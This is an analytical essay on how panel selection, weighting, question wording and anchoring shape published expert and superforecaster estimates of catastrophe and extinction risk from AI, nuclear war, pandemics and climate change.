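A survey with a low response rate can still show that at least a certain number of people hold an opinion. In answer to one version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Depending on how many nonrespondents agreed, that would be the opinion of anywhere from about 7% of the researchers contacted, or more than a thousand people, to 92%. The lower figure is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, but the range is too wide to show what most of them think.

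Suppose that researchers whose estimates are above the survey's median were *k* times as likely to answer as those below it. Then only 1/(1 + *k*) of everyone contacted would give an estimate above that median. If *k* is 2, the survey's median is the 67th percentile among everyone contacted, and if *k* is 4, it is the 80th. Someone who thinks the published median is much too high can use this formula to calculate how strong the selection would have to be, and others can judge whether that is believable.

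Published margins of error don't account for people who never applied. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the XPT AI experts' median of 3%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing answers and recording how much the median changes. Because this method uses only those answers, it can show the effect of chance in a small group, but not how the missing people would have changed the median.

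The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the XPT report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later had an AI model compare the evaluators' suggestions with the journal version of the report. The model's output listed several major suggestions as left out, including further statistical metrics and inference. More inference of the usual kind would have helped readers judge the differences between groups on the panel, but not how representative the groups were, because that requires information about people outside the panel.

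### Can reweighting repair a panel?

The LEAP team recorded several traits of the people on its original lists. It uses raking, a standard method in opinion polling, to make the respondents match those lists. An analyst gives every respondent a weight of 1, adjusts the weights until the respondents match the lists on one trait, and then does the same for the next trait. Each adjustment can disturb the earlier ones, so the analyst repeats the cycle until the respondents closely match the lists on every trait.

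The example below uses LEAP's actual shares for two traits. Of 100 respondents, 28 have EA ties, compared with a target of 14, and 8 work at top labs, compared with a target of 18. The overlap between the two traits is invented.

| Respondents | Number of people | Total weight after correcting EA share | Total weight after correcting lab share | Final total weight | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
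| EA ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| EA ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| No EA ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| No EA ties, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |

The analyst first halves the weight of everyone with EA ties and raises everyone else's by about a fifth. The lab employees now have a combined weight of 6.8, so she multiplies their weights by about 2.7 to reach 18 and slightly reduces the rest. This raises the EA share back to 15.9%, so she has to correct it again. After a few more rounds, the weights settle.

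The real procedure weights the four professions equally and also adjusts for age, gender, experience, education and continent. It reduced the EA share in the first round from 28% to 12% and raised the top labs' share from 8% to 16%. Murphy and colleagues then compared the weighted and unweighted medians for each forecast. The typical change was zero in each of the three rounds, and the largest change for experts was 0.38 standard deviations of the forecasts. The main conclusions stayed the same.

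This is reassuring about those questions, though a little less than it seems. People often answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at exactly 20% even when the weights change considerably. Two corrections can also cancel out. For example, reducing the weight of people with EA ties might lower a forecast, and increasing the weight of lab employees might raise it again.

Raking corrects only for traits the team recorded, and it assumes that respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same traits. In the example, four lab employees without EA ties carry 13% of the total weight. If they answered because they were more worried than their colleagues, raking would give their worry more influence.

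The first three rounds also didn't ask about catastrophe. Changing a group's weight matters only if the group answers differently from everyone else. People with EA ties might forecast AI's electricity use much as other experts do, so their share of the panel would matter little, but they may differ far more from other experts on extinction. If their average estimate of extinction risk were 15% and everyone else's were 3%, reducing their share from 28% to 14% would lower the panel's average from 6.4% to 4.7%. Stable forecasts about electricity are therefore weak evidence that forecasts of extinction would be stable too.

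Organisers could test for selection more directly by recording a trait closer to the opinion itself, such as whether a researcher signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about global priorities, which Kestin and Soares later put to their audience. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. The signatures are public, so organisers could mark the signatories on their list before sending invitations, then compare their response rate with everyone else's. Many worried researchers never signed, and signatories may be more willing to answer surveys for other reasons, such as a taste for public debate. But if signatories answered at several times the normal rate, the organisers would have good reason to suspect that their median was too high, and they could include the signatures among the traits they use for raking.

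## How much does the reported AI risk change with the panel?

The LEAP team asked its panel about catastrophe in the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. The medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

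These answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. It is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. A critic of an earlier round's scenarios objected that even the slow one described something close to human-level AI. If that is still true, the 2% estimate doesn't apply to a world in which AI stalls.

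Two panels can therefore agree on how dangerous each future is and still report different total risks. Suppose both put the risk at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. A panel that thinks slow progress is 80% likely arrives at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, while one that thinks rapid progress is 80% likely arrives at 8.4%. An organiser who recruits people who expect rapid progress may therefore get a higher estimate, even if none of them is unusually worried about powerful AI.

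The order of the groups changed when the question was about a smaller harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round, in which experts and superforecasters forecast similar progress, with the experts expecting more where they differed. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, so their low figures in the XPT probably came from doubts that any harm would grow to kill hundreds of millions of people.

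### The XPT's figures by group

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's organisers had split existential catastrophe into two types, catastrophe and extinction, and the tournament asked about each. In 2022, the AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For extinction from AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction.

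The other experts' answers on extinction suggest that knowledge of AI was not the main reason for this gap. The general existential-risk experts gave 4.75%, more than the AI experts did, and the nuclear and biological experts gave 2%. Replacing every AI expert with a nuclear or biological expert would have lowered the headline figure by a third, while replacing them with superforecasters would have lowered it by seven-eighths. Some of the other experts may have copied the AI experts, as one biologist recalled doing, so the one-third difference might have been larger if everyone had answered alone.

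In the XPT, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute gave these figures in its announcement of the results, along with 20% and 9% for a catastrophe from any cause. People often misquote the 6% and 1% as the risk from AI. The mistake is easy to make because the AI experts' first-round median for extinction from AI alone was also 6%.

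The medians changed even when they were calculated from only part of the same group. After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a further survey, and 21 of the AI experts and 78 of the superforecasters answered the relevant part. The median tournament forecast was 2% among those 21 experts, compared with 3% for the full group, and 0.225% among those 78 superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for the full group. The individual forecasts were unchanged, so the medians fell by a third or more only because they left out people who hadn't answered the later questions.

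Selecting forecasters who were good at predicting other people's answers had a larger effect. Nobody could check the long-run forecasts in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top-scoring 20% of AI experts gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. The top-scoring 20% of superforecasters gave 0.088% for extinction, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If the top-scoring experts were drawn from the 32 AI experts, there were only six or seven of them, so a few unusual answers could account for much of the drop from 12% to 3%.

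The later survey also shows how much of the gap came from different expectations about technology. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to substitute fully for human labour existed by 2070. Under this assumption, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%, so the ratio between them fell from about 9 to 6. On a logarithmic scale, that closes roughly a fifth of the gap. When participants instead assumed that world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, the medians were 3% and 1%, which closes half of the gap. McCluskey's guess that half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become is therefore at the top of this range, but only 23 experts answered these questions, and the questions covered extinction from any cause, not just AI.

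### Samples of AI researchers and of worried people

The AI Impacts survey reached far more people. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered its best-known question, about extinction or similar disempowerment, in 2023.

The results of the newer 2024 round were slow to appear. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that they "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025). At the end of 2025, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a page about the survey's methods, but no new results.

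People who work on preventing the disaster give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median answer from AI researchers in 2023.

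The question left the cause open, which may have raised the answers a little. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and that some had read memos promoting those ideas before answering. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views long before. Both could be true, and if people were invited because of their settled views, the survey would measure those views accurately but give little information about anyone else's.

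Forecasters who enter contests about AI progress also tend to worry about its risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of one such group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The comparison slightly understates the difference, because people who answered exactly 10% count towards the researchers' share but not the forecasters'.

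Selection is most extreme when a report quotes only one person. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of extinction within a few decades at 25%. Journalists have good reason to report what such people believe, but a reader who collects these figures is sampling only people who chose to announce an estimate.

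The institute has also tried a panel with no volunteers, asking four leading AI models in September 2026 for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Their median was 12.3%. For 2050, their median was 6%, and their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so those two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Dropping any one model could move the median by up to a quarter, to as low as 4.5% or as high as 7.5%. The models were also trained on human writing, including many published estimates of this risk, so they are not independent of the people in the other panels.

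### Which figures can be compared?

| Outcome | Date | Group | Wording | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2022 | XPT AI experts | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Same | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Same threshold, with AI as the direct cause | 5% |
| Catastrophe | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Same, if progress is slow | 2% |
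| Catastrophe | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Catastrophe | September 2026 | Four AI models | Same threshold, with AI as the proximate cause | 12.3% |
| Extinction | 2022 | XPT general existential-risk experts | AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Extinction | 2022 | XPT AI experts | Same | 3% |
| Extinction | 2022 | XPT nuclear and biological experts | Same | 2% |
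| Extinction | 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Same | 0.38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2023 | AI researchers, from Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | February 2026 | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | 25% |
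| Extinction or disempowerment | March 2026 | Harvard audience before the talk, from Kestin and Soares | As for AI researchers, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The four extinction rows are the most comparable, because everyone answered the same question in the same tournament. The two XPT catastrophe rows are equally comparable with each other. Comparing them with the LEAP experts is reasonable but rougher. The threshold is the same, but the answers were given four years apart by people recruited differently, and only the XPT participants had debated for months. The three disempowerment rows have similar wording but different deadlines and assumptions, so only large differences between them are informative.

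A difference between two groups' figures can't be attributed to the groups alone if they were asked about different outcomes. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, so the same people's answers differed by a factor of four. Matching figures can also mislead. AI researchers in 2023 and LEAP experts in 2026 both gave 5%, but the researchers were asked about human extinction or permanent loss of power, while the LEAP experts were asked about an event that nine-tenths of humanity might survive.

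Some surveys count much smaller events as catastrophic. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where catastrophic meant a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The death threshold in the XPT and LEAP is one-tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times higher.

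### Mixing two groups

An organiser who combines experts and superforecasters into one panel has to choose how many of each to include. Take two groups whose median estimates are 0.38% and 3%, as for extinction in the XPT. Suppose that opinion in each group follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of its members are within a factor of ten of its median. If *w* is the experts' share of the panel, the pooled median *m* is the number that satisfies

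*w* F<sub>E</sub>(*m*) + (1 − *w*) F<sub>S</sub>(*m*) = 0.5,

where F<sub>E</sub>(*m*) and F<sub>S</sub>(*m*) are the shares of experts and superforecasters whose answers are at or below *m*.

The median is about 0.6% when experts make up 25% of the panel, 1.1% at 50% and 1.8% at 75%. Raising the experts' share from 25% to 75% therefore triples the reported risk, even though no individual forecast changes. The XPT had 32 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, so pooling them would have given a median of about 0.6% under these assumptions, and a headline using that figure would have been similar to one using the superforecasters' median alone.

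The pooled median always lies between the two group medians, 0.38% and 3%. For any figure below 0.38%, fewer than half of each group gave an estimate that low, and for any figure above 3%, more than half of each group gave a lower estimate. Changing the proportions of the two groups can therefore move the result by a factor of 7.9 at most. To get a figure outside that range, an organiser has to recruit different kinds of people.

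The assumed spread is, if anything, too narrow. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, a standard deviation of about 1.2. Best guesses also leave out each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that in LEAP's earlier rounds, this uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed roughly equally to the overall uncertainty.

The median moves smoothly in this example because many people from both groups have estimates near 1%. As the organiser adds experts, the middle position passes from one person to the next, and each holds a slightly higher estimate than the last. In symbols, the median changes with *w* at the rate

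[F<sub>S</sub>(*m*) − F<sub>E</sub>(*m*)] ÷ f(*m*),

where f(*m*) measures how densely the pooled answers cluster around the median. If few people hold middling views, f(*m*) is small and the median moves fast.

The two sides in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* ended at 0.12% and 20%, with few estimates in between. Suppose a panel draws on two such camps, and most people in each give estimates within a factor of two of their camp's median. The table compares that panel with the one whose estimates are spread more smoothly.

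| Share from the more worried group | Median, overlapping groups | Median, two separate camps | Mean, overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6% | 0.16% | 6.7% |
| 45% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 55% | 1.2% | 8% | 10.3% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 15% | 12.7% |

Raising the worried share of a 100-person panel from 45% to 55% means replacing ten members. This raises the median by about a quarter if the two groups' estimates overlap, but more than twenty-fold if the groups form two separate camps. When the camps are equal in size, the median is 1.5%, an estimate that hardly anyone on the panel holds. A team whose panel is divided like this would inform readers better by publishing each camp's figure and size.

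### Why the mean is so much higher

The table's last column gives means for the overlapping groups, with impossible answers above 100% counted as 100%. These means are seven to eleven times the medians. Answers of 4% and 60% have the same effect on a median of 3%, since both are above it, but the 60% answer adds fifteen times as much to the mean. Very low answers can't balance the high ones, because lowering an answer from 1% to one in a million takes less than one percentage point off the sum of the answers, while raising it from 1% to 90% adds 89 points.

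In the AI Impacts survey, the more worried half of respondents accounted for about 85% or more of the mean estimate. The median was 5%, so the less worried half averaged at most 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27.4%.

This makes the mean more sensitive to a few extra alarmed respondents. If 100 people answer 1% and ten more answer 80%, the median remains 1% but the mean becomes 8.2%. In panels where most people are alarmed, however, the mean and median are closer, because no answer can exceed 100%. The safety leaders' mean was 1.4 times their median, compared with 3.2 times for the AI researchers. At Harvard, where Kestin and Soares used the midpoints of broad ranges, the mean before the talk was 50.5% and the median 50%.

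The median is the better measure for someone who wants the view of a typical researcher. Someone who needs one probability for a decision, and regards each respondent as equally likely to be correct, has a reason to use the mean, because the chance that the worried respondents are right is part of the risk. But that argument gives everyone on the panel equal credibility, including people who joined because they were worried, so knowing how the organiser recruited the panel is even more important when using the mean.

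### How much could the wording explain?

Changing a question's wording can change the estimate far more than changing the panel. When the Forecasting Research Institute's team asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The fall for extinction from AI alone was 600,000-fold. The team changed the format and the examples together, and readers disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in" makes them think of lotteries. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect.

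A member of the institute's staff thought the framing had probably affected the XPT's participants less than the public, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a third of it, on a logarithmic scale, would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to about 0.04%.

Experts' answers to related questions do change with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers implied a date 17 years away, and the second group's implied one 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 24 years away to 93, although the two milestones are nearly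 the same.

Their questions about extinction produced smaller differences. On one wording, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, so the median was at least 10%, compared with 5% on the best-known version. But all these versions asked for percentages, so they don't show how researchers would answer if asked for odds after seeing a list of rare events.

These wording effects don't explain why AI experts and superforecasters disagreed in the XPT, since both groups answered the same questions in the same format. Wording could create a gap only if it affected one group more than the other. If it affected both equally, new wording might lower the experts' 3% to 0.03% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.0038%, and the experts' figure would still be about eight times as high. Wording could therefore account for much of the level of both estimates without changing the ratio between them.

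### Earlier estimates as anchors

The XPT's background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates from surveys and individuals. By one reader's count, four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The reader suspected that the experts had been afraid to move far from 5%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting the anchoring.

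A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought that anchoring had instead lowered the estimates, because many forecasters took Toby Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to seem more extreme. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, using their own numbers.

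If both groups had anchored equally on 5%, anchoring would have raised the superforecasters' estimates much more than it moved the experts', and their true opinions would be further apart than the published medians. Anchoring could explain the whole gap only if the experts were far more suggestible. If both groups privately believed 0.38% and the superforecasters ignored the list, the experts would have had to move 80% of the way to 5% on a logarithmic scale to reach 3%. Their first-round median of 6% is even harder to explain this way, because anchoring on 5% can't move anyone past it. Anchoring might explain some of the gap if the experts were looking at the higher figures, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

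### Did opinions simply change with time?

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some later panels might be more worried because AI had improved so much by then. The participant who had given 22% later reported an estimate in the 30s.

People who stay on a panel usually change their forecasts less than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares LEAP participants' forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how AI's impact would compare with that of earlier technologies. 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome still rose from 38% to 53%. But these forecasts are about AI's importance, and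 someone can raise theirs without becoming more worried about the risk.

The safety leaders' 25% in 2026 is five times the AI researchers' 5% in 2023. A generous allowance for wording is a factor of 2, the largest difference that Grace and colleagues' versions clearly imply. A generous allowance for the passage of time is a factor of 1.5, based on the participant whose estimate rose by half. Together they explain a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.7 for the choice of people. If wording and time had no effect, the choice of people would explain the full factor of 5. Even 1.7 is a substantial difference, and what else we know about the two groups suggests that the true factor is closer to 5.

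The passage of time doesn't easily explain why LEAP's estimate is lower than the XPT's. AI experts gave 12% for a catastrophe in 2022 and LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026, although AI had become far more capable in between. If that progress made experts more worried, the change of panel and procedure must have lowered the estimate by more than seven percentage points. Many of LEAP's experts are economists and policy specialists, while the XPT's had volunteered for a long tournament about existential risk. The XPT's participants also had months to discuss the question, but debate lowered the AI experts' estimates for extinction, so LEAP's shorter procedure doesn't obviously explain its lower figure. The institute could separate the effect of time from the effects of panel and procedure by asking the XPT's AI experts the question again. Any change in their answers would show the effect of time,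 and the remaining difference from LEAP would come from the people it recruited and the way it questioned them.

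## Is the pattern the same for nuclear, biological and climate risk?

The gap between experts and superforecasters might be specific to AI, a young field with no agreement on what training qualifies a person to judge the danger. Nuclear policy, biosecurity and climate science are older fields with recognised degrees and careers. If recognised credentials were enough to produce agreement, experts and superforecasters should be much closer on those risks.

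Measured as a ratio, the gap between experts and superforecasters is almost the same for nuclear extinction risk as for AI. In the XPT, the median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%. The expert figure is 7.4 times the superforecaster figure, compared with 7.9 times for extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but that comparison is in percentage points, and very small probabilities can't be many points apart.

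The table gives the ratios for other outcomes, one of them from a separate nuclear panel in 2024. The experts are specialists in the relevant risk, except for crop failure, where the figure covers all the XPT's experts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from engineered or natural pathogens by 2100 | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
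| More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 (2024 panel) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| World crop production falls by at least 70% within three years, by 2100 | About 6% | About 6% | About 1 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100 | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |

### What a nuclear credential leaves out

People with degrees in international relations or security studies have studied arsenals, alliances, treaties and deterrence, which affect whether a nuclear war starts and how far it spreads. Whether the war would end humanity depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, how badly harvests would fail, and whether scattered survivors could feed themselves and rebuild. Atmospheric scientists, agronomists and disaster researchers know more about those questions than most nuclear strategists.

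Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. That chance is 6.9% for the nuclear experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 3.7, while their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ only by a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the disagreement over extinction is therefore about what happens after the catastrophe, which the nuclear experts' credential doesn't cover. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot, than about the chance of conflict.

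Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Several pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live on the Arctic tundra and on isolated Pacific islands. One team noted that much of the research on nuclear winter came from people who had campaigned for arms control, and couldn't tell whether the campaigning had shaped their models or resulted from them.

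Experts have little data even on the chance of nuclear war. Some participants counted no nuclear catastrophes since 1945, and others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. A few applied the rule of three, under which the annual probability of something that hasn't happened in *n* years is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. With *n* = 77 the limit is 3.9% a year, and a risk that high would make a catastrophe about 95% likely by 2100, so the historical record rules out very little. Participants who added up Cold War near misses had to guess how close each one came to war, and governments may still be keeping others secret.

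Few of the nuclear specialists answered the tournament's optional questions. The median probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 was 4.5% among domain experts and 4% among superforecasters, but only four domain experts answered. Only one domain expert predicted the number of warheads in the world, so the published expert median is that person's forecast.

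### A panel with an entrance requirement

The institute set firmer criteria for the experts on its next nuclear panel. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) required at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years' experience and a relevant graduate degree. They emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. Another 41 superforecasters also completed it. Among the experts, 86% had a relevant postgraduate degree, most commonly in international relations.

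The panel estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. In the XPT, the median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 was 3.4% among experts and 1.83% among superforecasters. The experts with better-documented credentials therefore differed more from the superforecasters, by a factor of 5 rather than 1.9, although the two studies asked different questions.

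This is partly because of the superforecasters' answers. Ten million deaths is about one-eightieth of the XPT's threshold, so it should be much more likely. The experts' estimate rose from about 0.12% a year in the XPT to 0.24%, but the superforecasters' fell from about 0.06% to 0.05%. The superforecasters on the second panel may have been less worried, or people may not adjust their answers much for the size of a disaster.

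The middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%, and Williams and colleagues found no significant relationship between experts' forecasts and their years in the field. People in government tended to give lower figures and people in advocacy organisations higher ones, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Fourteen biologists, doctors and students

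"Biosecurity expert" describes people with a wider mix of skills. A specialist in health security knows how governments detect and contain outbreaks, while a synthetic biologist knows what a laboratory can make. Neither qualification covers who would want to release a pathogen or what would happen to the last isolated communities. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten with a degree in ecology and evolutionary biology noted that natural pathogens rarely drive a species extinct on their own, and more often wipe out a population that is already small.

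Williams, who also wrote up the XPT's biological results, describes the 14 biorisk experts who answered the survey before the tournament. Six specialised in health security, two each in technology policy, infectious-disease forecasting and computational biology, and one each in synthetic biology and bioengineering. None had ecology as a listed specialty. Eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors, one was a professor, and two had other advisory or strategic roles. Some people had more than one role. (The main XPT report has 12 biorisk experts. The count of nuclear experts likewise varies between 12 and 13.)

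When a reader asked whether these people were unusually worried, the team said it expected they were. It had recruited some of them through the Effective Altruism Forum, and supposed that people attending a global health security conference would be less concerned. It also said it wasn't clear what a sampling frame for biosecurity would look like.

The published extinction figure comes from the survey after the tournament, which only seven of the 14 completed. If these seven were a random draw from their profession, each would have an even chance of being above the profession's true median, and the probability of all seven being on the same side of it would be 2 × (½)<sup>7</sup>, or 1.6%. The true median would therefore lie between their lowest and highest answers with about 98% confidence. Leaving out those two answers reduces the confidence to 87.5%, so a 95% interval has to include all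 seven. With 14 people, the interval would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, and with the 110 nuclear experts, from roughly the 45th answer to the 66th.

Seven answers can show that some trained people take a danger seriously. But seven are too few to estimate a profession's median to within a factor of ten if the answers vary by more than that, and one synthetic biologist can't represent the whole field.

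The organisers also kept the biological questions out of the debates, because they feared that discussing how to kill billions of people with a virus would spread dangerous ideas. They asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in the surveys, without collecting written reasons. Hadshar, who summarised the institute's AI results, reports that the superforecasters' final median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. For extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 0.0018%. The biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from both kinds together at 1.01%, 84 times the superforecasters' combined figure. One participant who had joined as a biology expert recalled failing to persuade the superforecasters that advances in synthetic biology increased the danger, and partly blamed the secrecy.

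Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts gave a slightly lower figure than the superforecasters for a catastrophe from natural pathogens, so they were not more worried about every biological risk. Both groups could start from the historical record. Teams commonly put the rate of diseases that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. They then argued about how much vaccines and antibiotics had reduced the danger and how much air travel had increased it.

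The groups also gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with those for the separate routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

### Why the XPT left out climate

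The XPT included nine climate experts, but its organisers asked nobody to estimate the chance that climate change would cause extinction. They reported that they had followed expert advice. In pilot interviews, climate specialists said they would give extinction an extremely low probability, and they expected the damage to build up too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

Climate experts have perhaps the best-known reason to sound an alarm, yet those interviewed talked the organisers out of asking the question. That counts against the suspicion that experts always exaggerate the danger they study. It isn't a measured result, though, because the organisers interviewed only some climate experts and published no probability. The five-year limit also excludes a slow collapse from which humanity never recovers, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Climate scientists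 can say a good deal about temperature and rainfall in 2100, but their training doesn't cover whether failing harvests would bring down governments, or whether the governments that followed could recover.

The question about crops was the nearest substitute for one about climate risk. Williams reports that experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, about 2–3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. Most participants thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, with climate change among the others, so the agreement is weak evidence about climate risk.

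The panel also had no category for specialists in asteroids or volcanoes. The superforecasters gave natural disasters a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that this question excluded natural pathogens.

### Do experts differ more on their own subject?

In the XPT, the 13 nuclear experts and the 45 experts from other fields both gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and the general existential-risk experts gave 7.24%. Specialist knowledge of nuclear policy made no visible difference to the estimate it should have helped with most. That knowledge helps less with estimating the chance of nuclear extinction, which the nuclear experts put at 0.55%, nearly three times the 0.19% from experts in other fields. The general experts gave 0.7%, which fits the idea that time spent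 thinking about extinction matters more than a nuclear background, but only 14 general experts answered.

Experts and non-experts agreed even more closely in a 1997 survey described by Williams and colleagues. The 11 nuclear experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and the 23 non-experts gave 30%.

The specialists don't seem to have simply exaggerated the risks they study. The XPT's nuclear and biological experts gave extinction from AI a higher probability than either group gave extinction from its own subject. In the 2024 panel, experts chose the regional conflict they knew best, then estimated how likely each conflict was to be the cause if a nuclear catastrophe occurred. Korea specialists gave the Korean Peninsula 28%, compared with 20% from everyone else. The difference was five percentage points for both Russia–NATO and China–US, neither statistically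 significant, and zero for India–Pakistan. Any tendency to rate one's own subject as more dangerous is small compared with the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters.

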